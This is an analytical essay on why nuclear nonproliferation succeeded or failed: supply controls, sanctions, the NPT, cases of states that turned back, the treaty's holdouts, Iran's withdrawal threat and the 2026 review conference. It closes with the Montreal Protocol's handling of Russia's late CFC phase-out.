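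The physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that supply controls can work for much longer. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any import that suppliers could control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he considers it "misguided" to think that most countries' ability to build a bomb depends on what they can buy abroad.

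Libya is a difficult case for Kemp's argument. It had oil money, designs and crates of parts, but it never got a working plant. Kemp may be right that centrifuges are simple enough for a well-run team of engineers to build, but some of the governments that most wanted them could not put such a team together. Supply controls probably work better against badly run programmes than against capable ones.

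### Why threats worked better than sanctions

Controls that cannot stop a nuclear programme may still slow it down, as the political scientist Lisa Koch argued in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). A longer programme is more expensive and gives foreign governments more time to find it and apply pressure, and its sponsor may lose power or interest before it produces a bomb. On this view, delay is useful only if something else stops the programme in the extra time. Pakistan began its programme in 1972 and could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s. The controls may have delayed it by years, but too little else happened in that time to stop it.

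Besides limiting what countries could buy, the United States tried to dissuade them from seeking nuclear weapons. From 1976 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing equipment under certain conditions, or that tested a bomb. Under the harshest of these, the Glenn Amendment, a non-nuclear state that tests a device loses American arms sales, most aid and government credit, and its government can no longer borrow from American banks except to buy food (Highsmith 2023, *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*). The president cannot waive these penalties without a new law.

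The policy appears at first to have failed. Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear programme already under way, and they succeeded in only three. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book, lists South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002 among the failures.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, explains that this count is misleading because sanctions fall mainly on governments that have already decided they can bear them. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend on American troops, loans or trade, and a believable threat of sanctions stops them before they begin. The other five have little to lose and start anyway, and sanctions later stop one of them. Imposed sanctions then have a success rate of one in five, although American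 policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, whether or not he took NPT membership into account. He also noted that nearly a dozen countries started bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since.

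The timing fits Miller's argument, but also other explanations. The NPT took effect in 1970 and the suppliers met in London in 1975, just before Congress acted. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of American pressure from that of the other changes. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same, so both superpowers gained by refusing everyone. American threats might not have worked if the Soviet Union had been willing to help the same countries.

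Coe also disputes Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan took American help and continued their nuclear programs, but both expected to get the help whatever they did, so it gave them no reason to stop.

Ariel Petrovics's *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (2018) is much less favourable to coercion. It analysed more than 8,000 observations from 1945 to 2012, each covering one country in one year. It found that the most common coercive tactics did more to risk proliferation than to encourage a government to reverse course, and that the most important factor was what the target inferred from a policy about its own security. This can be consistent with the more favourable finding, because an ally threatened with losing protection has reason to think a bomb programme would make it less safe, while an enemy threatened with attack has reason to think it needs a bomb.

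American leverage is also shrinking. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that the United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment in a binding agreement, but it had to settle for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia were ready to sell reactors on easier terms.

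### Did the NPT itself hold anyone back?

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That record may reflect which states joined more than any effect of the treaty. Ireland, which had pushed for such a treaty since the 1950s, was never going to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option and stayed out. If every state had chosen on this basis, members would have fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour.

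Researchers call this a selection problem, and simply comparing members with non-members cannot solve it. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address it. They used the other treaties a government had joined to estimate how willing it was to accept such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members of similar willingness. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty has some effect of its own.

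They give two reasons why the treaty might keep states from building a bomb. Inspections let each government see what its neighbours are doing, which gives it less reason to build one out of fear, and they make cheating riskier. The treaty also gives domestic opponents of a bomb something to appeal to.

The method's weakness is that a government may readily sign treaties on trade or the sea and still want nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu list 13 statistical studies of the NPT's effect, and the results vary. CSIS's follow-up, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, raises in its subtitle the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no statistical method could answer it from the available history.

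Some states that joined the NPT wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not simply select states that had no interest in them. South Korea ratified it in 1975 while secretly working on a bomb, and Iraq and Libya joined and cheated. These cases don't show that signing changed the governments' minds, but they do show that membership subjected them to inspections and legal duties they would have preferred to avoid.

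### States that turned back

Statistics cannot easily show why a particular government gave up. The best-known cases had different causes, and in most of them several came together.

| Country | How far it got | What probably decided it | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Weapons research; plans to buy a French reprocessing plant | American threats to the alliance | Canada's terms for a reactor sale |
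| Taiwan | Research reactor and reprocessing work | American pressure, applied twice | An informant inside the programme |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Less threat from abroad and a new president | Hope of ending its isolation |
| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants, no bombs | Better relations and civilian rule | Economic trouble |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 inherited strategic warheads | Weak control over them, and pressure from both sides | Fuel, money and security assurances |
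| Libya | Centrifuge parts, no working plant | A deal to end its isolation | Fear of attack; a seized shipment |

South Korea began its programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. When it tried to buy the French plant, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship and the financing of a power reactor. South Korea dropped the plan in early 1976. Denial of supply came last, because France had been willing to sell. More important, South Korea relied on the American army, and it had probably misjudged the consequences of its programme because it started before Congress made the threat of sanctions believable.

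The United States has had to reinforce South Korea's decision not to build nuclear weapons. In April 2023, after North Korea's weapons had revived talk of a South Korean bomb, the United States promised closer nuclear consultation and more visible deployments in exchange for South Korea renewing its promise not to build one. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the United States having to "pay more" for the same result.

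Taiwan gave way in 1977 and closed its reprocessing work, then resumed secret research in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and American pressure forced Taiwan to shut its research reactor. Taiwan no longer had a defence treaty with Washington by then, but it still bought American arms and got about half of its electricity from nuclear plants that used American-supplied fuel. Dependence on a supplier can therefore give leverage even without a formal guarantee, but Taiwan broke its first promise and stopped only after someone inside the programme reported it.

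South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them all. Supply controls failed to stop it from building them. The United States withheld reactor fuel from the mid-1970s, but South Africa mined its own uranium and built its own enrichment plant. Its security improved in the late 1980s, as the Soviet threat faded and Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw the troops that had fought South African forces in Angola. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to end apartheid and the country's isolation. He had the bombs dismantled before South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Critics suspect that he also did not want to leave them to a black-majority government. The change of president and the improvement in security came so close together that nobody can say whether either alone would have been enough.

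In Argentina, denying nuclear supplies partly backfired. The United States restricted exports of enriched uranium in the late 1970s, and Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant, which it revealed in 1983. Brazil's navy also had a secret enrichment project, although historians disagree about whether either government had decided to build a bomb. Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint inspection agency. Both later joined the NPT. The change of government seems the best explanation for this cooperation, but the military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, so the rivalry was easing before they left power. Neither country needed an outside power to guarantee its safety, because each was mainly worried about the other.

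Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine lacked the time and money to take control of the warheads itself. It also needed good relations with Russia and the United States, which both wanted the warheads moved to Russia. In return for giving up the warheads, Ukraine received reactor fuel and American money for dismantling weapons. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

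Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* disputes many observers' conclusion that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons, pointing out that Russia's own arsenal has not stopped Ukraine from striking targets deep inside Russia. Ukraine might also have had no peaceful way to keep the weapons in 1994. Still, a government asked to disarm today can see that the assurances signed that year did not protect Ukraine.

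Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its programme. It had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and its secret talks with Britain and the United States began just before the invasion of Iraq that March, though some American officials credited the invasion for Libya's decision. In October 2003 the Western powers diverted a German ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network, which made it hard for Libya to deny what it was buying. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up little in exchange for trade and recognition, because the plant he was surrendering did not work.

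Washington lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004. Such relief matters for later bargains because a government gains nothing by complying if the penalties stay. Miller (2019) urges the United States to make relief prompt and meaningful, for instance through export credits, and sometimes to lift penalties unrelated to the nuclear dispute. Gaddafi got sanctions relief, but nobody had promised to protect him from a revolt. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped overthrow him by supporting rebels, who killed him that October. Days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's 2003 deal a way of disarming a country before invading it.

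## States that never joined the nuclear treaty, or left it

Unlike Libya, four states outside the NPT have working nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nobody has persuaded them to disarm, so other governments have had to decide how to deal with them as nuclear-armed states. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates their arsenals as of January 2026.

| Country | Warheads | First nuclear test | Recent direction |
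|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 190 | 1974 | Small increase in 2025 |
| Pakistan | About 170 | 1998 | Stable in 2025, likely to grow |
| Israel | About 90 | None acknowledged | Probably stable |
| North Korea | About 60, with material for at least 90 | 2006 | Likely to grow |

Together these states have about 510 of the world's 12,187 warheads, or 4 per cent. The United States and Russia have almost 86 per cent. These figures are rough, because analysts estimate them mainly from the missiles and aircraft they can see and from the explosive material each country has probably made.

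### Why India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out

When the United Nations General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, four countries voted against it and 21 abstained, including India and France, according to the voting record included with the IAEA's text of the treaty. All 25 except India have since joined. Pakistan and Israel voted in favour but never signed. A government's vote was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would join.

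India's best-known statement of its case came from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, just after the country's 1998 nuclear tests. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) complained that the recognised nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. He argued that India had sought either disarmament by everyone or equal security for all, while the treaty approved five countries' weapons and preached to the rest. Indian officials had used the word "apartheid" about the nuclear rules since the late 1960s, according to Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*.

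Singh also argued that India lay between Pakistan and a rising China, both with nuclear weapons. Equal treatment under the treaty would answer his complaint about inequality but not this one. Neither argument explains why India tested in May 1998, since the treaty had been unequal for thirty years and China had been a nuclear power for longer. India already had what strategists called "recessed deterrence", meaning that everyone knew it could build weapons quickly, so it had no need to show them. Domestic politics probably explains the timing. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted an openly nuclear India, took office that March and ordered the tests within two months.

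Pakistan stayed out of the NPT because of India. It began its bomb programme in early 1972, weeks after losing a war in which its eastern half became Bangladesh. For years it offered to join the treaty if India joined at the same time. The offer carried little risk, because India was certain to refuse, but it shows that Pakistan had no deep objection to the treaty's separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states. A Pakistani government insider, in an account that the Federation of American Scientists put online, wrote that Indian leaders' intentions looked more aggressive every day between India's tests and Pakistan's own tests later that month.

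India's and Pakistan's positions are hard to change because each depends on what another country does. Pakistan will not accept nuclear limits unless India does, India will not unless China does, and China says the United States and Russia must first cut their much larger arsenals. A settlement between India and Pakistan alone would not address India's fear of China.

Israel has never said that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s it has said that it will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently agreed that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty as long as Israel stayed quiet about its weapons. The silence is useful to Israel because its enemies still believe in the weapons and are deterred by them, while Arab governments face less pressure at home to build their own and American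 presidents can avoid applying U.S. anti-proliferation laws to an ally.

If Israel joined the NPT, it would have to declare its nuclear material and open its main site, at Dimona, to inspectors. Even if it were offered membership as a recognised nuclear power, it would have to admit to having nuclear weapons in order to accept. Israel's ambiguity about its arsenal also hides its current activities. Kristensen and Korda note that construction at Dimona intensified in 2025 with no public explanation, and that the new building may be a reactor for making plutonium.

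### The cut-off date

The cut-off date of 1 January 1967 in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* meant that Pakistan and Israel, like India, could join only by disarming. Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon more than thirty years after that date. By most accounts, Israel assembled its first crude weapons only months after the cut-off, on the eve of the June 1967 war, and it has never openly tested one.

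Because China and France had tested before the treaty's cutoff date, they could join in 1992, after more than twenty years outside it, without giving up any warheads. Offering India the same terms would require amending the treaty. A majority of the parties must vote for an amendment, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's 35-member board. A majority of the parties, again including all of these states, must then ratify it. China alone could therefore block the change, as could any other party on the board, however small.

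Members have a further reason not to amend the treaty. Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* quotes one view that the treaty could not be re-created now, because none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would join. Governments that believe this will not want to reopen it to accommodate three states outside it.

The fixed cutoff date prevented governments from getting better treaty terms by testing a bomb. But the drafters provided nothing for a state that tested after that date and was not going to disarm. A separate agreement could have given such a state the duties of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, such as not helping others build bombs, without recognizing it as one. Instead, governments dealt with India and Pakistan case by case.

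### Sanctions after the 1998 tests

India's and Pakistan's tests triggered the harshest American sanctions law, the Glenn Amendment. Japan, a major donor to both countries, suspended new aid. In June 1998 the Security Council condemned the tests, told both governments to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT, and said neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

India had a large economy that depended little on foreign aid, and it got through fairly easily. Pakistan was close to running out of foreign currency. In the insider's account, depositors were emptying their foreign currency accounts so fast that the government had to freeze them, though he thought it could have avoided the panic that followed. He also thought Pakistan should have offered to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests right after its sixth explosion. It did not, so it suffered the consequences of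 testing without gaining any diplomatic credit for stopping.

Congress began loosening the sanctions within months, starting with farm exports, and gave the president the power to waive the rest. George W. Bush used that power in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan, even though neither India nor Pakistan had dismantled any part of its nuclear weapons program.

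Meanwhile Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, held a long series of talks with Singh. The United States wanted India to sign the test ban, stop making explosive material for weapons, limit its missiles and tighten its export controls. India improved its export controls and kept to the testing moratorium it had announced, but it did not sign the test ban. Talbott later wrote a book about the talks. In its first chapter, which Brookings (2016) published online, he says that he and Singh called their task "engagement" and explains that dialogue need not change anyone's mind.

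### An exemption for India and a refusal for Pakistan

In July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would try to open civilian nuclear trade with India, although India did not meet the NSG's full-scope rule. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and allow inspectors into the civilian ones.

India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, finished or under construction, under permanent IAEA inspection by 2014. It also promised to accept a version of the Additional Protocol, continue its testing moratorium, follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export lists, support talks on a ban on making fissile material for weapons, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. The other eight reactors and the weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors, and India would decide whether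 to classify any reactor it built for itself in future as civilian. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and some other members of the group had strong doubts but gave way under heavy American pressure, and the group granted the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

Pakistan asked for the same and the United States refused. The scandal over A. Q. Khan's sales was only a few years old, and the United States also wanted India as a counterweight to China, a role Pakistan could not have earned by improving its conduct. China then sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming that the sales came under an agreement older than its own entry into the NSG in 2004. Several other suppliers doubted this claim. Pakistan's new reactors are under inspection, so in practice it got some of what India got, but from only one seller and without the recognition.

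India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. China insisted that members first agree on how to treat applicants from outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this kept India out because the group decides by consensus. Years later, both countries were still waiting. The order of entry matters to Pakistan because if India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's application indefinitely.

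### Did the exemption reward refusal?

Supporters of the exemption point out that thirty-four years of denying India nuclear supplies had not persuaded it to disarm, and that it was not going to. The exemption put inspectors in plants where there had been none. It also gave India, which last tested a bomb in 1998, a reason not to test another, because its foreign suppliers might stop selling it reactor fuel.

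Most of India's other promises required little change in its behaviour. It had already kept its testing moratorium for ten years, and it had no record like Khan's of selling bomb technology. Critics said that the suppliers had made concessions in return for good behaviour that India was already showing.

They also said that imported fuel would help India make bombs, even though none of it could go into one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and burns 450 in power reactors, leaving 50 for weapons. If its inspected reactors, which use 300 tonnes, switch to imported fuel, its other reactors still need 150 tonnes of its own uranium. The country then has 350 tonnes left for weapons, seven times as much as before, without diverting any from an inspected plant.

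Since winning the exemption, India has expanded its arsenal only slightly more than Pakistan has. At the time, each country had about 60 or 70 warheads by outside estimates. India has since added some 120 or 130, and Pakistan, which has no exemption, has added about 110. But Pakistan may have built more because it feared what India could now do with its own uranium. In that case, the exemption enlarged both arsenals, and comparing the two would hide its effect.

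The more serious charge is that accommodating India weakens other countries' reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. Soon after the 1998 tests, the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that countries would come to see nuclear weapons as a legitimate way to raise their prestige, and that the weapons might begin to spread widely. Brazil and South Africa, which had accepted full nuclear inspections, could fairly ask what they had gained from their restraint if India could buy reactors and keep its bombs.

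No such race has followed. Since 1998 only North Korea has joined the list of nuclear-armed states, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty five years before India's exemption. India's route is also hard to copy. A government would need to have stayed out of the treaty from the start, since leaving would mean abandoning inspections it had accepted, and it would need to be important enough for Washington to spend years on its behalf. *Think Again* argues for accommodation, whether or not one approves of India's bomb, on the grounds that perceived unfairness is a political force and that neither India nor Pakistan will roll back its programme without equity.

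The exemption was probably a reasonable bargain with India but a poor precedent, because the suppliers never said what another holdout would have to do to get one. The ozone treaty let members trade with any outsider that complied. The suppliers could have offered India and Pakistan comparable terms, such as signing the test ban and ending production of fissile material for weapons. India might well have refused. But Pakistan would have had a reason to improve its conduct, and critics could not have said that India got the exemption because of its size.

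### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying reactors. It did not let inspectors in until 1992, and they soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it declared. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

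That deal broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years before. Many members think that a suspended notice does not remain valid, and that a state should not be able to escape responsibility for a violation by leaving. But the Security Council did nothing about the withdrawal, and it imposed its first sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, almost four years after expelling the inspectors.

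North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests, the last in September 2017. The UN Security Council's first sanctions covered arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. By the end of 2017 the Council had also banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than four-fifths in 2018.

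The sanctions hurt North Korea enough to make it negotiate. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un offered to close part of his main nuclear complex if the United States lifted the most painful sanctions, but President Donald Trump refused. The sanctions did not stop the weapons program. According to Kristensen and Korda, North Korea kept making material for nuclear bombs throughout 2025 and unveiled a new intercontinental missile. It has not tested a bomb since 2017, but that may be because it learned what it needed from its six earlier tests.

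Enforcement has also weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had reported on sanctions violations. China and Russia, two of North Korea's most important trading partners, can each veto any new UN sanctions.

The Security Council has tried to discourage other states from leaving the same way. In 2009 it declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and it encouraged suppliers to include in their contracts a right to take back nuclear goods if the buyer leaves the treaty. A supplier would still have trouble recovering a working reactor from a country that refused to return it.

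### Iran's threat to leave

Iran is still a member of the treaty. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. That August, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring the UN sanctions that a 2015 nuclear deal had lifted.

That deal stopped permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect Iran from renewed sanctions. Once a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not stop the sanctions returning in late September 2025, but they refused to recognise them. The rule restored the sanctions in law but did not ensure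 that Iran's main trading partners would apply them.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In March some members of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal and develop peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the parliament's security committee, said the treaty had neither protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers nor brought it any benefit. He also said Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

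The bill has moved slowly despite its "triple urgency". Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* noted at the time that parliament had reportedly not sat since the strikes began. PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported only on 20 September that lawmakers had submitted an exit bill to the board that runs the chamber's business. Nine days later, the Russian newspaper Izvestia said an early exit was unlikely because neither Russia nor China supported one. On 23 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said that no decision to leave had reached the ministry, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*.

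Iran has good reasons to keep threatening to leave the treaty without doing so. Giving three months' notice would set its enemies a deadline for striking first, and leaving could lose it the support of Russia and China. Staying has few drawbacks for now. Good Morning America reported in May that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and had kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran's foreign ministry says the country cannot follow every procedure as it would in normal times because the strikes put its facilities at risk, according to Fakti.bg. Security may be a real concern, but Iran already has part of the secrecy that withdrawal would bring, without having to give notice.

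Rezaei's complaint will persuade people outside Iran too. The United States and Israel bombed Iran, a treaty member that had no nuclear weapons, while nobody has attacked North Korea, which left the treaty and built them. North Korea also has other protections, including an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul, but a frightened government may not separate their effect from that of the nuclear weapons.

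### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after those of 2015 and 2022. An important reason, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), was a line in the final draft that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites.

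The last draft hardly mentioned the countries outside the treaty. An early draft had expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, but Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the last one did not mention ridding the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons. Russia had apparently objected. Israel's absence from the treaty also contributed to an earlier failure, when the 2015 conference could not agree on a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

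The members did agree to hold a preparatory meeting in 2028 and a conference in 2031. But they lost a modest reform in the draft that would have required the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss reports on their own arsenals face to face with the other members.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure disastrous, but James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment says in the Physics Today article that good meetings did little to strengthen the treaty and bad ones did not damage it. Inspections do not depend on a conference document, which supports his view. However, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) warns that pressure to acquire weapons could mount in the five years before the next conference, while governments find it harder to justify effort on the treaty.

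### Why so few followed

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The arsenals of the four outside the NPT have grown and remain dangerous. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani bases that analysts believe have a nuclear role. Both sides tried to keep the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda think there was still a serious risk of rapid escalation. Nuclear technology also spread from some of the four. Khan's network in Pakistan sold centrifuges, and North Korea helped Syria build a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

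Other governments did limit the number of imitators. The treaty helped, and Acton calls it "pivotally" important because the inspections that keep civilian nuclear plants from military use depend heavily on it. American protection, and the threat of losing it, probably mattered at least as much for the countries best able to build a bomb, such as Japan, West Germany and South Korea.

The outsiders' own experience was a weaker deterrent. The consequences for India were bearable and it won acceptance, so a government that looked only at India might have been tempted to follow it. But few other countries had the same motive. India and Pakistan each faced an enemy that had nuclear weapons or was about to get them, and neither had an ally it trusted to defend it. Israel's founders believed that its neighbours meant to destroy it.

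Some states could soon feel compelled to build nuclear weapons because a rival has them. In 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Neither India's bomb nor Israel's put him in that position, although Israel is much closer to Saudi Arabia and has had nuclear weapons since before he was born.

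## Producers who broke the rules inside the ozone treaty

Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, so anyone who makes banned CFCs today does so inside a member country, whereas the nuclear treaty's hardest cases are mostly outside it or threatening to leave. The Protocol's members have had to deal with two very different cases. Russia warned them that it would miss its deadline. Some twenty years later, factories in China made a banned gas that did not appear in any government's figures.

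### How members handle a breach

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* sets out the procedure for breaches that members adopted in 1992. A government that suspects another of breaking the rules can write to the secretariat with evidence. The secretariat can also raise a case if it notices a problem in a country's figures. A government that has made its best efforts and still cannot comply can report itself.

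Cases go to the Implementation Committee, ten governments that the other members elect for two years. The committee looks for an "amicable solution". It cannot punish anyone, and it can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. The accused government may join the discussion but may not help write the recommendations, which go to the meeting of all the members for a decision.

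Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), a legal study of the Russian case, lists the possible responses to a member that breaks the rules. The first is help, such as money, technology and training, followed by formal cautions. The harshest is suspending some of the member's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funding.

One of the procedure's designers, quoted by the OECD, said it was mild because governments that felt they were on trial would become defensive, and the ozone layer would suffer. He added that breaches often came from technical, administrative or economic problems. In 1998 members became a little stricter. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10*, the committee should make recommendations about countries that persistently break the rules, but it should also consider any progress they have made.

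The procedure depends heavily on what governments report. In August 1997, 38 governments had not yet reported their 1995 figures. Much of the committee's work is still checking such data. In 2025 it told Armenia that it needed more information before approving a change to the country's HFC baseline, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. The committee can catch bad figures this way, but not a factory that the government doesn't know about.

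### Russia's late phase-out

Russia was the procedure's first big test. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty in 1988 as an industrial country, and Russia ratified the 1990 amendments within a month of the Soviet collapse. It therefore had to stop making and using CFCs by 1 January 1996, like the United States. It was also the main supplier to at least 20 countries in the former communist bloc, so its factories affected their compliance. In May 1995 it told the other members that it would miss the deadline.

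Until then Russia had met its limits, but only because its economy had collapsed. Its production of ozone-depleting substances fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998, according to the World Bank. The factories were still there and could restart if demand returned.

The Russian government asked for up to five more years to comply, foreign money and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty, and that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from a duty. Werksman concludes that Russia used these arguments to win sympathy. Russia had a stronger complaint about money. As an industrial country, it was supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund and could not draw on it, while Brazil, which was richer by some measures, could. Yet Russia was then lobbying to join the OECD, the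 club of richer nations.

The committee treated Russia's announcement as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one. Russia and the committee could not agree on monitoring and trade, so in December 1995 the members adopted the committee's terms over Russia's objections. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could keep selling to other former Soviet republics if it made sure that they did not resell the chemicals. Foreign aid would depend on Russia settling with the committee any questions about its conduct. In July 1996 Russia began enforcing export limits, which, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*, allowed it to sell to developing countries and its former Soviet neighbours but to no other members.

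Members never formally granted Russia the extra five years. They accepted that the phase-out would be gradual, and a year later the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25* recorded that Russia was in breach. A new deadline would have formally put Russia back in compliance, weakened the case for restricting its exports, and encouraged other governments to ask for extensions.

The committee had no money of its own and could not punish Russia, but it could hold up Russia's grants from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The GEF required the committee's endorsement before it would pay for ozone projects in a country that had come before the committee. The GEF offered up to $60 million to convert Russian firms that used the chemicals.

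The chemical plants needed a separate deal. In October 1998 ten donor countries promised $19 million to close them, on top of $10 million from the GEF, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia made about 9 per cent of the world's CFCs at the time but had almost half of the capacity. Seven companies could together have made about 140,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year, as edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports. Most of that capacity was idle, so the combined $29 million came to about 20 cents per kilogram of capacity but about $2.40 per kilogram of what Russia actually produced in 1998.

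The companies were paid only after inspectors had confirmed the closures, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Russia missed its interim targets for 1999 and 2000, but the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* dates the end of its CFC production to 20 December 2000. That was almost exactly five years late, the delay Russia had asked for. Russia's figures for 2001 confirmed the phase-out, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*.

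The aid may not have made the closure faster. The treaty's experts told members that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out, because Russian firms that depended on the chemicals would go bankrupt in a shrinking market. They advised against this because thousands of people would lose their jobs. The aid probably made the result more certain, since bankrupt owners can sell a plant to someone who restarts it.

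Russia was also an unusually easy country to influence. It never rejected the treaty's aims, it needed the goodwill of rich countries, and leaving would have put its export markets at risk. A richer government that refused to admit a problem would have been much harder to influence with the same procedure.

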